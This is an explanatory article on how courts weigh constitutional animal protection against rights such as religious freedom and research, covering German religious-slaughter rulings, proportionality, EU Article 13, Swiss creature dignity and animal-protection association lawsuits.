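# Animal protection as a constitutional value weighed against fundamental rights

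## The conflict, the courts and the test they apply

Several constitutions, and one of the European Union's two founding treaties, require the state to protect animals, but they do not give animals rights. A person who wants to do something to an animal that the state forbids can often invoke a fundamental right, meaning one the constitution guarantees against the state, such as the right to practise a religion, do research or follow an occupation. Judges then have to weigh the state's duty against the person's right, and courts in Europe, Latin America and India have reached very different results.

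Germany's Animal Protection Act forbids butchers to drain the blood of a warm-blooded animal without first stunning it (making it unconscious). A Muslim butcher who believes that his religion forbids stunning, and whose customers come to him because they share that belief, may apply for an exceptional permission. If the authority refuses, he can sell imported meat whose origin he cannot vouch for, sell meat that he would not eat himself, or close the shop. If it agrees, sheep and cattle will be conscious when he cuts their throats. A Turkish butcher in Hesse took this dispute to the Federal Constitutional Court, Germany's highest court in constitutional matters, which ruled in his favour in its *Judgement of the First Senate of 15th January, 2002* (2002).

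The same conflict exists throughout the European Union. Hehemann (2021) explains in *Religious Slaughtering, a Stunning Matter* that a 2009 EU regulation generally requires stunning before slaughter, exempts religious slaughter, and lets member states adopt stricter rules.

### Stunning, and who objects to it

Slaughterhouses stun animals so that they do not feel the cut. One common tool is the captive bolt, a steel rod that a gun drives against the forehead. The penetrating version enters the brain and causes fatal damage. Electrical stunning through the head alone causes an epileptic seizure from which the animal wakes, whereas a current that also passes through the heart stops the heart. A head-only current leaves cattle unconscious for 20 to 170 seconds (Musk and Johnson 2024, *A Comparison of the Methods of the Pre-Slaughter Stunning of Cattle*), so the slaughterman has to cut at once.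 The same paper describes a newer method that heats the brain with microwaves; six cattle treated this way recovered fully within half an hour.

Stunning is reversible if the animal, left alone, would regain consciousness and live on unharmed. When the slaughterman then cuts its throat, the animal dies from blood loss, as it would without stunning. According to *Islam and Veterinary Science*, New Zealand scientists developed head-only stunning, which is reversible, for halal meat after the country came to depend on Middle Eastern buyers for its lamb at the end of 1979. Grandin's *Questions about death of the animal when different stunning methods are used* mentions a 1980s test in which stunned cattle recovered and could graze.

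Muslim authorities broadly agree that the animal must be alive at the cut and that its blood must flow out, but they disagree about what "alive" means. *Stunning Compliance in Halal Slaughter* (Sazili, Kumar and Hayat, 2023) reports that some scholars require the animal to be conscious, while others require only a beating heart. Those who require only a heartbeat can accept reversible stunning, and many have, including a fatwa council at Al-Azhar University in Cairo in 1978, the Islamic Fiqh Council in Mecca in 1987 and a Yemeni council in 2006. In Britain, about 88% of halal meat comes from stunned animals, according to *Non-stun slaughter in the UK*, a campaigning page from the animal welfare label RSPCA Assured.

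Other Muslim authorities reject every form of stunning. They fear that it kills some animals before the cut or holds back the blood, and they object that scripture does not mention it. The Halal Monitoring Committee, the largest British certifier of halal meat from unstunned animals, has ruled out ever certifying meat from stunned ones. The disagreement is partly factual. *The compatibility of modern slaughter techniques with halal slaughter* (Fuseini, Wotton and colleagues, 2017) cites a survey of 65 Islamic scholars in Britain, 58% of whom did not know that some methods of stunning are reversible. But evidence that a sheep's heart keeps beating after stunning gives no reason to change their minds to believers who take the Prophet's own way of slaughtering as the model.

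Jewish authorities require the animal to be healthy and uninjured when the knife touches it, and, as the Humane Slaughter Association's *Religious Slaughter* explains, they hold that the usual methods of stunning, including electrical ones, injure it. Reversible stunning therefore addresses the main Muslim concern but not the Jewish objection. Evidence about blood does not resolve that objection either. According to The Forward's *British Lawmaker Says Stunning Animals May Be Kosher*, a politician was encouraged by a finding that the meat of stunned animals holds no more blood than other meat, but a spokesman for the lobby group Shechita UK replied that the ban on consuming blood was not the reason for the objection.

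*The stunning and slaughter of cattle within the EU*, a review of the halal market, says the Jewish community unanimously rejects any stunning during shechita, the Jewish method of slaughter. That is true of stunning before the cut, but HuffPost's *Mandate to Stun Animals After Kosher Slaughter* names three leading Orthodox authorities, from the 16th and 20th centuries, who allowed stunning immediately afterwards. Kosher authorities in Australia have adopted this practice. Politicians have confused the two kinds of stunning. The Dutch Party for Animals cited a Conservative rabbi's paper in support of a ban, and the Rabbinical Assembly's *Clarification Regarding Stunning and Schechitah* objected that the paper permitted stunning after the cut but did not endorse it before.

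A parliament that requires reversible stunning can point to the many believers who accept it. But the people who sue are believers who reject it, and a secular judge is badly placed to tell them that they have misread their own religion.

### The four steps of proportionality

Many courts use a test called proportionality to decide whether the state may limit a right. In a 2016 judgment on police surveillance, the Federal Constitutional Court summarized the test: a power must have a legitimate aim, be suitable and necessary for achieving it, and not impose a burden out of proportion to it. The test would apply if, for example, a town forbade a parish to ring its church bells from May to July because bats were raising their young in the tower, and the parish invoked freedom of religion.

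1. Legitimate aim. Sparing the bats must be a purpose for which the law allows the town to limit freedom of religion.
2. Suitability. Silence must do the bats some good. If the floodlights drive them out and the bells do not bother them, the ban fails here.
3. Necessity. No milder measure may protect the bats equally well. If they put up with the small bell, the town may silence only the large one.
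4. Balancing. What the ban costs the parish, three months of weddings and funerals without bells, must not outweigh what it gains for the bats.

Some lawyers count three steps, because they treat the aim as part of suitability. Nothing in the result depends on it.

Laws seldom fail on suitability. The legal theorist Alexy gives a rare example in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, a German rule that required falconers to pass a shooting examination, which did nothing to promote the proper practice of falconry. Laws fail more often on necessity. Germany once banned puffed rice sweets because buyers might mistake them for chocolate. The Constitutional Court struck down the ban because a label would have protected buyers just as well.

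Balancing is the step that lawyers argue about most. Alexy's rule for it is that the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He has also put the rule into a formula. For each side one multiplies three things: how severely the decision would affect the interest (I), how much the interest weighs in the abstract (W), and how reliable the factual assumptions are (R). Then one divides:

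weight of the right in this case = (I × W × R for the right) ÷ (I × W × R for the opposing aim)

Alexy grades severity as light, moderate or serious, with values of 1, 2 and 4. The right prevails if the quotient in his weight formula is above 1, and the aim prevails if it is below 1. At exactly 1 there is a stalemate, and the legislature may choose.

Suppose the ban burdens the parish lightly (1), but freedom of religion weighs heavily in the abstract (4). The bats gain moderately (2), their protection has a moderate abstract weight (2), and the facts are equally certain on both sides. That gives 4 ÷ 4, a stalemate. Petersen (2020), in *Alexy and the “German” Model of Proportionality*, objects that the figures are arbitrary. The three grades form a ranking, which does not show how far apart they are, so one could as well have chosen 1, 10 and 15. The same assessments would then give 15 ÷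 100, and protecting the bats would prevail.

Alexy answers that each number stands for a statement, such as "this interference is serious", which a judge has to justify by argument. That is a fair description of what judges do, but it means the arithmetic adds little. Petersen also accepts balancing, because people routinely choose between things that have no common measure, and somebody has to choose here. For him the question is whether judges or an elected parliament should do it. He finds that the German court weighs much as Alexy describes when it upholds a statute, but usually relies on narrower grounds when it strikes one down.

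The bats in the example have no right that a court could weigh against the parish's right, but their interest can still count in two ways. It can be the aim of the ban, and it can be the measure of the ban's benefit, because suitability, necessity and balancing all depend on how much distress the silence prevents. Their interest would not count if the town had silenced the bells so that the neighbours could sleep, even if the silence had saved every bat. Nor does it count if the law lists the purposes for which a state may limit a right and protecting animals is not one of them. The European Convention on Human Rights lists public safety, public order, health, morals and the rights of others as grounds for limiting the practice of a religion, and does not mention animals.

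In practice the animal's interest and human feelings about it are hard to separate. In the butcher's case the Federal Constitutional Court accepted the protection of animals as a legitimate aim, and added that the stunning rule took account of the feelings of broad sections of the population. In the balancing, it described animal protection as a public interest to which the population attaches great importance. This leaves open whether the sheep's pain counts in itself or only because the public cares about it. The court also saw no final scientific answer to how much suffering stunning prevents, and let parliament's assumption stand because it was at least justifiable.

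### Rights without a limitation clause

Whether protecting animals is a legitimate aim for restricting a right depends on how the constitution frames that right. Many rights have a limitation clause, which allows parliament to restrict them by statute. For these rights, an ordinary animal protection act is enough to make the aim legitimate, and the judge goes on to the remaining steps. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, guarantees freedom of religion, science and art without such a clause.

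These freedoms still have limits. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Ban on wearing a headscarf for legal trainees is constitutional* (2020), a press release on a case from Hesse, sets out the doctrine. Since the Basic Law does not expressly allow limits on freedom of religion, any limits must come from the constitution itself, either from the fundamental rights of other people or from community values with constitutional status. The state also needs a sufficiently specific statute. In that case the values were the neutrality of the state, the proper functioning of the courts and the freedom of others from religion. The judges found that none of the competing interests clearly outweighed the rest, so they respected the legislature's decision. This matches Alexy's stalemate, except that the court did not assign numerical weights.

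Animals have no fundamental rights, so their protection can limit freedom of religion or science only as a community value with constitutional status. *Einführung in das Tierschutzrecht*, an introduction to German animal protection law, explains that on the prevailing view it had no such status in Germany until 1 August 2002, when an amendment added animals to Article 20a of the Basic Law. Before then, on this view, a scientist or believer could object that the Animal Protection Act was only a statute, and the judge would not weigh the animal's suffering against the religious or scientific gain, however extreme the suffering or small the gain. Höfken, Häfner and colleagues (1997), in *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes*, a bill from the Green group in parliament, gave as one reason for amending the constitution that the Act was no longer enforceable where it conflicted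 with rights that a statute alone could not limit.

The Constitutional Court could uphold the stunning rule in January 2002, half a year before the amendment, because it relied on the general freedom of action in Article 2, which any valid statute can limit. It did so because the butcher was not a German citizen, and the Basic Law reserves freedom of occupation for Germans. The court used freedom of religion only to strengthen the Article 2 right. According to *Schächten* (2007), a paper by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, this approach meant the court did not have to decide whether freedom of religion can be limited. Some scholars called it a trick. They argued that religious slaughter belonged under freedom of religion from the start, and that the rule requiring stunning or a permit was unconstitutional until the amendment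 provided a constitutional basis for limiting that freedom.

German lawyers disagree about whether an ordinary statute can limit freedom of religion. The Federal Administrative Court, the highest court for disputes with public authorities, held in 2000 that it can, because a clause the Basic Law took over from the Weimar constitution subjects freedom of religion to the general laws. If that is right, a statute could limit freedom of religion to protect animals even before the amendment. The Constitutional Court and most scholars read the Basic Law differently. On their reading, judges may weigh animal protection against freedom of religion only because of the amendment, and they must look for the compromise that limits both as little as possible. The amendment did not specify how much weight animal protection should get.

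EU law avoids this difficulty because the Charter of Fundamental Rights has one limitation clause for all its rights. A limit must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, serve an objective of general interest that the EU recognises, and be proportionate. Hehemann notes that animal welfare counts as such an objective.

### Which court answers to which

No single court ranks above all the others. A national constitutional court decides whether a law is compatible with the national constitution. If the case also depends on EU law, a national court can pause it and refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, and a court of last instance normally must. The answer binds the national court, which then decides the case. On matters of EU law, the Court of Justice's rulings prevail over national law. It ruled in 1970 that national law cannot override Community law,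 as EU law was then called, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 29 May 1974* (1974).

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU, applies the European Convention on Human Rights. People who have lost in their national courts can bring a complaint there against the state. If the court finds a violation, the state must comply with the judgment, but the court cannot annul a statute. It also leaves national authorities some room for judgment, called the margin of appreciation, which can be wide in matters of religion. Nobody can appeal from Luxembourg to Strasbourg, because the EU has not joined the Convention, but the Court of Justice must protect Charter rights at least as strongly as the Convention protects the matching rights. One law can therefore come before all three courts, each applying a different text. This happened to the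 Flemish rule that animals must be stunned even in religious slaughter. The Belgian Constitutional Court sent questions to Luxembourg and upheld the rule after receiving the answer, and the Jewish and Muslim complainants then went to Strasbourg.

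## How constitutions and treaties protect animals

When a right has no limitation clause, a judge can weigh an animal's suffering against it only if the constitution protects animals. The strength of that protection depends on what the constitution requires of the state. Some European constitutions make animal protection a goal of the state, the EU treaty obliges lawmakers to consider animal welfare when they make policy in other areas, and the Swiss constitution refers to the dignity of living beings.

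### Three words in the Basic Law

After reunification in 1990, a joint commission of both chambers of the German parliament reviewed the Basic Law. Citizens sent it 170,000 submissions about animal protection, the second-highest number on any issue, as Haupt reports in *The Nature and Effects of Constitutional State Objectives* (2010). The proposal to add animal protection to the Basic Law still fell short of the required two-thirds majority in the commission.

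In 1994 the German parliament adopted the first version of Article 20a, which obliged the state to protect the natural foundations of life. The clause covered animals only as species, although the Christian Democrats (CDU and CSU) argued that it already covered animals. Cornelie Sonntag-Wolgast, a junior minister, later explained that it protected foxes as a species in their habitat, but not the individual fox. A Berlin court left it to a researcher to judge whether his plan to sew shut the eyes of newborn monkeys was ethical. Nattrass (2004), in *“Und die Tiere” Constitutional Protection for Germany’s Animals*, takes the ruling to imply that the constitution had to mention animals expressly to protect them.

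Between 1994 and 1998, every party in the Bundestag, Germany's directly elected chamber, except the Christian Democrats introduced its own bill to add animal protection to the constitution. The Christian Democrats let the bills stall in committee. More drafts followed after the Social Democrats and Greens came to power in 1998. The liberal FDP wanted to protect animals against avoidable suffering and harm within the limits of existing law. The socialist PDS wanted to allow animal experiments only where they were indispensable for human health, according to *Animal Protection as a Constitutional Goal*, a page from DRZE, a German reference centre for bioethics. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, proposed a separate Article 20b, under which the state would respect animals as fellow creatures (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Staatsziel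 „Tierschutz“)*).

In 2000 the four parties in favour gave up their own versions and agreed to add three words to Article 20a, *und die Tiere* ("and the animals"). On 13 April, 391 members voted for the compromise and 205 against, leaving it more than fifty votes short of the two thirds of all members that an amendment needs. Nattrass puts the shortfall at six votes, based on two thirds of the votes cast.

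By 2001 eleven of the sixteen German states, including CSU-governed Bavaria, had put animal protection into their constitutions. Federal law overrides state law, so these clauses could not limit rights under the Basic Law, but they made it harder for the Christian Democrats to call the idea alien.

The Christian Democrats changed their position after 15 January 2002, when the Constitutional Court ruled for the Muslim butcher from Hesse. The press reported the ruling as a failure of the law to protect animals, and the Christian Democrats, who had blocked the amendment, took the blame in an election year. Edmund Stoiber, their candidate for chancellor, then supported the amendment. One of the party's speakers, Wolfgang von Stetten, told the Bundestag that Stoiber's wishes had played a part in the change.

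The ruling was an odd reason to amend the constitution, because the court had upheld the stunning rule. Von Stetten himself warned that anyone who now wanted to ban religious slaughter without stunning would need very good reasons.

On 17 May 2002 the Bundestag adopted the three words by 542 votes to 19, with 15 abstentions, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 14/237* (2002), the record of the sitting. The amendment needed 444 votes to pass. Fifteen of the sixteen states approved it in the Bundesrat, and it took effect on 1 August.

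### What a state objective requires

Article 20a of Germany's Basic Law requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life and animals, partly out of responsibility for future generations (German text in Maisack 2018, *Staatsziel Tierschutz*). The state must do so within the constitutional order, through legislation and, in accordance with law and justice, through the executive and the courts.

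Lawyers call a clause of this kind a state objective. The usual definition, which goes back to a 1983 expert commission report, is a constitutional norm with binding legal force that requires the state to observe or fulfil a certain task continuously. Haupt describes a state objective as a principle rather than a rule. A rule attaches a fixed consequence to fixed conditions, whereas a principle is an open-ended goal that state bodies pursue by weighing it against other goals. A state objective binds all three branches of the state, but no citizen or association can sue to have it fulfilled.

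Parliament has the main duty to pursue the objective of animal protection. It may decide when and how to act, and whether existing law already does enough, but it may not abandon the objective. Some commentators add that it may not lower the existing level of protection. Officials and judges must take the objective into account when they interpret statutes and apply the proportionality test. The objective has the same rank as fundamental rights, so neither prevails automatically.

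The four parliamentary groups behind the amendment explain in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Staatsziel Tierschutz)* (2002) that the new words extend protection to individual animals. The state has to protect them from unsuitable keeping, avoidable suffering and the destruction of their habitats. Parliament should take into account how highly developed different animals are and reconcile their protection with other legitimate interests.

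Article 20a cannot limit a fundamental right on its own. Sonntag-Wolgast told the Bundestag that a statute must first turn the goal of protecting animals into concrete rules. A prosecutor cannot charge a painter with violating Article 20a, but if the Animal Protection Act forbids what he does to a bird, Article 20a allows that ban to limit his freedom of art.

The animal protection objective in Article 20a of the Basic Law is also a weak means of forcing parliament to legislate. The Constitutional Court leaves politicians wide discretion and intervenes only when they clearly contravene an objective. The more precise an objective is, the more it compels. Article 26 requires the state to make preparations for a war of aggression a crime, so parliament had to pass a criminal statute, but Article 20a names no statute, standard or deadline. In December 2024 the left-wing party Die Linke complained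 in a motion, *Ein Tierschutzgesetz, das Tiere schützt* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2024), that the state had ignored the objective in every parliamentary term since 2002 and that a planned reform of the Animal Protection Act had come to nothing. An opposition party has reason to make its criticism that strong, but the failed reform does show that the clause can do little when parliament does not act.

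### What opponents feared in 2002

Some critics called the amendment symbolic. They argued that citizens would expect a state objective to change things, discover that they could not enforce it, and lose respect for the constitution. The disappointment might be worse with animals, because many people have strong feelings about them. Haupt replies that a constitution also has the political purpose of declaring the values on which a society rests. Renate Künast, the minister for consumer protection and agriculture, gave the more practical answer that constitutional judges would no longer need contorted arguments to justify protecting animals.

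Her answer is better because she names a legal effect. But the critics were right that some hopes for the clause were too high. Eva Bulling-Schröter of the PDS expected it to end the suffering of many animals, while Marianne Klappert, a Social Democrat who had campaigned for it for ten years, told people who asked that there would still be animal experiments the next day.

Von Stetten reported a warning from 48 university deans that restrictions or excessive bureaucracy could end medical research in Germany. Heinz Schmitt, a Social Democrat, assured scientists that the approval procedure for experiments would stay the same and that the amendment was not meant as an additional hurdle. Norbert Geis, a Christian Democrat, said that researchers would rightly have to give stronger reasons for using animals. Schmitt's and Geis's statements are hard to reconcile. If animals now count for more against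 research, authorities will sometimes have to refuse experiments they previously had to allow. If that never happens, the deans' fears were unfounded and the amendment did little for animals.

The most fundamental objection concerned human dignity, which Article 1 of the Basic Law protects and which no amendment may affect. Rupert Scholz, a Christian Democrat and constitutional lawyer, argued that giving animals their own rights would break with the constitution's focus on human beings. Geis said that such an amendment would itself be unconstitutional. Hermann Bachmaier, a Social Democrat, replied that it is consistent with human dignity to respect animals for their own sake and to recognize that humans are not the measure of all things.

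Geis agreed to the amendment, arguing that people have a duty to protect animals because cruelty violates the dignity of the person who commits it, and that this duty does not presuppose that animals have rights. Members voted for the same three words for different reasons. When Sonntag-Wolgast said that the amendment would protect animals as individuals, Geis called out that this was wrong, although his own group had introduced the bill and its official reasons refer to individual animals. Scholz, who had helped to negotiate the text, abstained.

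### The path to Article 13

The treaty that founded the European Economic Community in 1957 classed live animals as agricultural products. In 1992 the governments attached a declaration to the Maastricht Treaty. It called on the European institutions and the member states to pay full regard to the welfare requirements of animals when making laws on agriculture, transport, the internal market and research. The declaration was not binding.

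In 1997, EU governments turned an earlier declaration on animal welfare into a protocol to the Treaty of Amsterdam, with the same legal force as the treaty itself. The protocol came into force in 1999. Its preamble described animals as sentient beings, and the governments added a requirement that lawmakers respect national rules and customs. The Lisbon Treaty moved the text into the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) as Article 13, which has been in force since December 2009. Article 13 added fisheries, technological development and space to the list of policies covered, and moved the reference to sentience from the preamble into the binding text.

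Article 13 is also one sentence, and each part of it limits or supports the others:

- "In formulating and implementing" certain policies. The duty applies to agriculture, fisheries, transport, the internal market, research and technological development, and space. Trade with countries outside the EU, the environment and culture are missing from the list.
- "The Union and the Member States". National authorities have the duty as well, but only when they help to make or carry out these EU policies.
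- "Since animals are sentient beings". This gives the reason for the duty, which is that animals can feel.
- "Pay full regard to the welfare requirements of animals". Lawmakers must take welfare seriously into account. They do not have to choose the option that is best for animals.
- "While respecting" national provisions and customs, in particular on religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. This restricts the duty.

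The Court of Justice interpreted "full regard" as a modest duty in 2001, when the words were still in the protocol. Ms Jippes, a Dutch woman who kept sheep and goats as pets, wanted to vaccinate them against foot-and-mouth disease. Community law prohibited this because the policy was to kill infected herds. She argued that EU law contained a general principle that nobody may expose animals to unnecessary suffering. The court found no such principle in the protocol or elsewhere and upheld the ban on vaccination. But it held that the institutions had to take the animals' welfare into account, and that judges could check this when reviewing whether a measure was proportionate. The reference to sentience is now more prominent, but the duty is still to pay "full regard", so the case remains a good guide to its strength.

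The final clause of Article 13 requires the EU to respect the "legislative or administrative provisions and customs of the Member States". The article gives believers and bullfighters no rights of their own. A state that exempts religious slaughter from stunning can rely on the clause to defend the exemption. On the wording alone, a state that restricts the exemption can also rely on it, because the restriction is a legislative provision relating to religious rites. A believer who objects to the restriction therefore has to invoke freedom of religion under the Charter.

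### Dignity in the Swiss constitution

Switzerland's first constitutional clause on animals banned slaughter without stunning. Voters adopted it by popular initiative in August 1893, after a campaign in which antisemitism played a large part. The ban allowed no exceptions, which left judges no room to weigh it against fundamental rights. In 1973 voters replaced it with a general federal power to legislate on animal protection, now Article 80, but Parliament kept the ban as a statute.

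The idea of animal dignity entered the Swiss constitution through the debate on genetic engineering. The magazine *Beobachter* had launched a popular initiative against abuses of reproductive and genetic technology, and parliament drafted a counter-proposal, which nearly 74% of voters approved on 17 May 1992. The new provision required the federal government to respect the *Würde der Kreatur*, the dignity of the creature, when it regulated the genetic material of animals and plants.

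When Switzerland adopted a new constitution in 1999, the provision became Article 120. Its first paragraph protects human beings and their environment against the misuse of gene technology. The second requires the Confederation to legislate on the use of reproductive and genetic material from animals, plants and other organisms. In doing so, the Confederation must take account of "the dignity of living beings" (in the official English translation) and the safety of humans, animals and the environment, and must protect the genetic diversity of animal and plant species. The French text refers to the "integrity of living organisms" instead of their dignity, although all the official language versions are equally binding.

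Unlike the protection in Article 20a and Article 13, this dignity does not depend on the ability to feel. Article 120 also covers plants, and an intervention can violate an animal's dignity even if it causes no pain. The article concerns only one field of law, but Parliament extended the concept to the treatment of animals in general in the Animal Protection Act of 2005. Swiss authorities and courts apply the act to experiments on monkeys, among other things.

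### Newer clauses

A separate constitutional act passed in 2013 commits Austria's federation, states and municipalities to animal protection. The act also covers sustainability, the environment, water and food supplies, and research (Austrian Parliament, 2019). Luxembourg's revised constitution, in force since July 2023, recognises animals as non-human living beings that can feel and obliges the state to look after their welfare.

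In February 2022 Italy added two sentences to Article 9 of its constitution, which had dealt with culture, research, the landscape and the national heritage. The first obliges the republic to protect the environment, biodiversity and ecosystems, also in the interest of future generations. The second leaves it to the national parliament, rather than the regions, to regulate by law the ways and forms of protecting animals. It presupposes that the state will protect animals but, unlike the German clause, does not require every state body to do so.

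Belgium amended Article 7bis of its constitution in May 2024 to require the federal state, the communities and the regions to ensure, within their powers, the protection and welfare of animals as sentient beings. The article is among the constitution's general policy objectives, so it resembles Germany's Article 20a more than the EU's Article 13. The Constitutional Court cannot strike down a statute merely because it conflicts with Article 7bis. The court upheld the Flemish stunning rule when the constitution still had no animal clause.

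Since 1988, Brazil's constitution has required the state to prohibit practices that subject animals to cruelty. Mexico amended Article 4 of its constitution in December 2024 to prohibit the mistreatment of animals.

### What the clauses can do

The clauses fall into five kinds, and Italy's is the only example of the fifth. The table shows how far each kind can help someone who wants to limit a right or make parliament act.

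| What the clause commands | Whom it binds | Can it justify limiting a right? | Can it compel legislation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State objective** (Germany, Austria, Luxembourg, Belgium) | All state bodies | Yes, if a statute sets the limit | Rarely, because parliament chooses the means and the time |
| **Duty to take into account** (Article 13 TFEU) | EU institutions and member states, in the listed policies | It supports animal welfare as an aim, but an EU or national law must set the limit | No, it governs how lawmakers decide once they act |
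| **Ban on cruelty** (Brazil, Mexico) | The state, and through it anyone who keeps or uses animals | Yes, and a court can use it against a statute that permits cruelty | It calls for laws against cruelty, but a court need not wait for them to strike down a permissive one |
| **Protected worth** (Article 120, Switzerland) | Federal lawmakers on gene technology, and by statute anyone who handles animals | Yes, as a public interest with a basis in statute | It orders a law, but Swiss courts must apply federal statutes even if they fall short |
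| **Mandate to legislate** (Italy) | The national parliament | It supports a statute that sets the limit | It calls for a statute but does not fix its content |

The difference between a constitutional ban on cruelty and an objective of protecting animals matters most when a parliament passes a statute that weakens existing protection. A German court reviewing such a statute has to ask whether parliament has clearly failed in its duty to protect animals, and parliament can cite its other measures for animals. A Brazilian court can ask whether the practice the statute allows is cruel.

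Courts still have to interpret a constitutional ban on cruelty to animals. If the constitution also protects culture, as Brazil's does, a court has to decide whether tradition can make a painful practice acceptable. Colombia's constitution does not mention cruelty to animals, so its Constitutional Court derived the duty to protect them from provisions on the environment and human dignity.

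## Who can enforce a protection when animals hold no rights

A constitutional clause can bind every state body and still have little effect in court, because judges act only when somebody brings a case. In Germany, a claimant normally has to assert that the authorities have violated her own rights. Animals have no rights, and an official who lets a scientist hurt a mouse does not violate any person's rights, so normally nobody can bring a case.

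### Why judges mostly hear one side

A scientist who wants to test a drug on mice needs a permit, which the authority may grant only if the experiment is indispensable and ethically justifiable.

If the authority refuses, a researcher can claim that it has violated her freedom of research, which gives her standing. She can sue in an administrative court and, if she loses, may be able to appeal to the state's higher administrative court and then to the Federal Administrative Court. She may also have a claim to restitution.

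If the authority permits a scientist to experiment on mice, the scientist has no reason to sue and the mice cannot. A neighbour or an animal protection society cannot sue either, because the permit does not infringe their rights. The permit stands even if a test without animals would have answered the scientist's question. The same applies when a butcher seeks a permit to slaughter sheep without stunning them.

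German lawyers say that only "too much" animal protection can end up in court. An unsure official knows that refusing a permit may lead to years of litigation, while granting one too generously has no legal consequences. Judges can also correct officials who were too strict but rarely those who were too lenient, so the precedents favor leniency too. Haupt expects the threat of lawsuits to make officials more careful, as she thinks it has in nature protection, where associations can sue.

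In May 2001 the Constitutional Court rejected a nature protection group's claim to standing because Article 20a, as a state objective, creates no individual rights and only the legislature can let associations sue. Haupt doubts that this reasoning applies to animals, because a landowner or resident can often claim harm when the state damages the environment, but no person can when it fails to protect a mouse. She concludes that parliament may have much less freedom to refuse standing to animal protection groups, but she does not say it has a duty to grant it.

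Parliament has still refused to give animal protection groups standing under federal law. Bills or motions from the Greens in 1997, the state of Schleswig-Holstein in 2004 and the Social Democrats in 2013 all failed. Environmental groups have had such standing since 2002, and the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty, obliges states to give them access to the courts. No comparable treaty exists for animals, although Article 20a protects both animals and the environment.

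Politicians can get around the problem through abstract review. The federal government, a state government or a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can ask the Constitutional Court to examine a law or regulation without claiming that it harms them. The court struck down Germany's regulation on caged hens in 1999 after such a request. In 2019 the state of Berlin asked it to examine the rules on keeping pigs, a case that Heintzen, Krieger and Buser (2025) turned into an exam question for law students in *Verfassungskonforme Schweinehaltung*. But abstract review doesn't cover the permit for a particular experiment, and it depends on a government or a large parliamentary minority being willing to bring a case.

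### Association actions in the German states

In early 2025, eight of Germany's sixteen states had a law that let animal protection associations sue without claiming a violation of their own rights, according to the parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2025). In all eight, a court can declare that an authority has broken the law. In some, it can also quash the authority's decision or order the authority to act.

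| State | Law since | Can the court quash a decision or order action? |
|---|---|---|
| Bremen | 2007 | Yes, since 2021 |
| Hamburg | 2013 | No |
| Saarland | 2013 | Yes |
| Rhineland-Palatinate | 2014 | Yes |
| Schleswig-Holstein | 2015 | Yes |
| Baden-Württemberg | 2015 | Yes, but not for animal experiments |
| Lower Saxony | 2017 | No |
| Berlin | 2020 | Yes |

bmt's *Übersicht über die Regelungen zum Verbandsklagerecht auf Länderebene* (2023), an animal protection association's overview of the state laws, is the source for the Baden-Württemberg exception. The exception matters because a declaration that an experiment was unlawful does not stop the experiment.

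An association can sue only if the state has recognised it. It must allege a breach of a rule that protects animals, in a matter covered by the purposes in its own statutes. It must also have commented during the administrative procedure if it had the chance, and it cannot challenge a decision that a court has already confirmed. The Deutscher Tierschutzbund, a national federation of animal protection societies, says typical targets are an overly hasty order to put down a dog or an authority's failure to act against backyard breeders.

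An association's recognition can be contested. Baden-Württemberg recognises only associations that have their seat in the state, work throughout it and have animal protection as their main task. PETA Germany, the German branch of the animal rights group, has its office in Stuttgart, the state capital, but the state's constitutional court left it without the right to sue there, according to the law journal RdL (2026). Berlin recognised PETA Germany in January 2021.

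Opponents of these laws warned of a flood of lawsuits and of tactical delays to research (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2016). North Rhine-Westphalia, which introduced association actions in 2013, had seven cases by the time its Christian Democrat and Free Democrat government let the law expire at the end of 2018. The government cited the small number as evidence that the law was unnecessary, and thought authorities and associations could settle their differences amicably. Verniers, in *The impact of including animals in the constitution*, finds this ironic given the earlier warnings, and points out that some of the seven cases were still undecided.

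One of the seven concerned goose pulling, a custom in which riders try to tear the head off a dead goose. The court accepted that the association could sue, but held that killing the geese could not be banned as long as people ate them. Standing therefore allows an association to bring a case, but the court still decides it under the ordinary statute.

The most important success took nine years. In 2017 an association in Baden-Württemberg sued because the veterinary office would not act against a turkey farm in the district of Schwäbisch Hall. According to the Albert Schweitzer Foundation, which supported the suit, the office had called the farm an example of good turkey farming because it followed the industry's voluntary guidelines. The birds lived in flocks of several thousand, in sheds with almost nowhere to retreat and nothing to perch on. The plaintiff's umbrella organisation, Menschen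 für Tierrechte (2026), complains that the courts spent almost four years on whether the association could sue at all.

The state's higher administrative court ruled for the association on 7 March 2024, holding that the voluntary guidelines did not amount to a scientific assessment (veterinary association TVT, 2024). On 23 April 2026 the Federal Administrative Court agreed that the conditions on the farm had violated the Animal Protection Act. *Putenhaltung in Deutschland* (DNR, 2026), a joint paper by several associations, summarizes the court's reasons. The guidelines did not show how crowding and bare sheds affect the birds' basic needs, or how far the drafters had put the farmers' interests first, so it was unclear whether anyone had weighed the animals' interests.

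The judgment also settled whether the states may create association actions, which lawyers had long disputed. The Animal Protection Act does not mention such actions, and this could be read as parliament's refusal to allow them. The Federal Administrative Court has now decided a case that an association brought under a state's law.

The court did not say how farmers must keep turkeys, so enforcement again depends on the authorities. In November 2026 a senior official said that the federal agriculture ministry had not yet decided whether to issue binding rules (lw-heute, *Putenhaltung*). That month Die Vegionale's *Soko Tierschutz zeigt 300 Putenmastbetriebe an* (2026) reported that an activist group had filed complaints against 300 turkey farms. Germany slaughters about 27.6 million turkeys a year.

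Associations have had less success challenging animal experiments. One in Berlin lost its case against a brain tumour experiment on 472 mice at the Charité hospital because the administrative court considered the experiment indispensable. According to *Gericht lässt Versuch an 472 Mäusen zu* (2026), in the advocacy magazine Die Vegionale, the court decided this without examining the alternatives. If that account is right, the association's standing did little to protect the mice, since whether an experiment is indispensable depends on whether alternatives exist.

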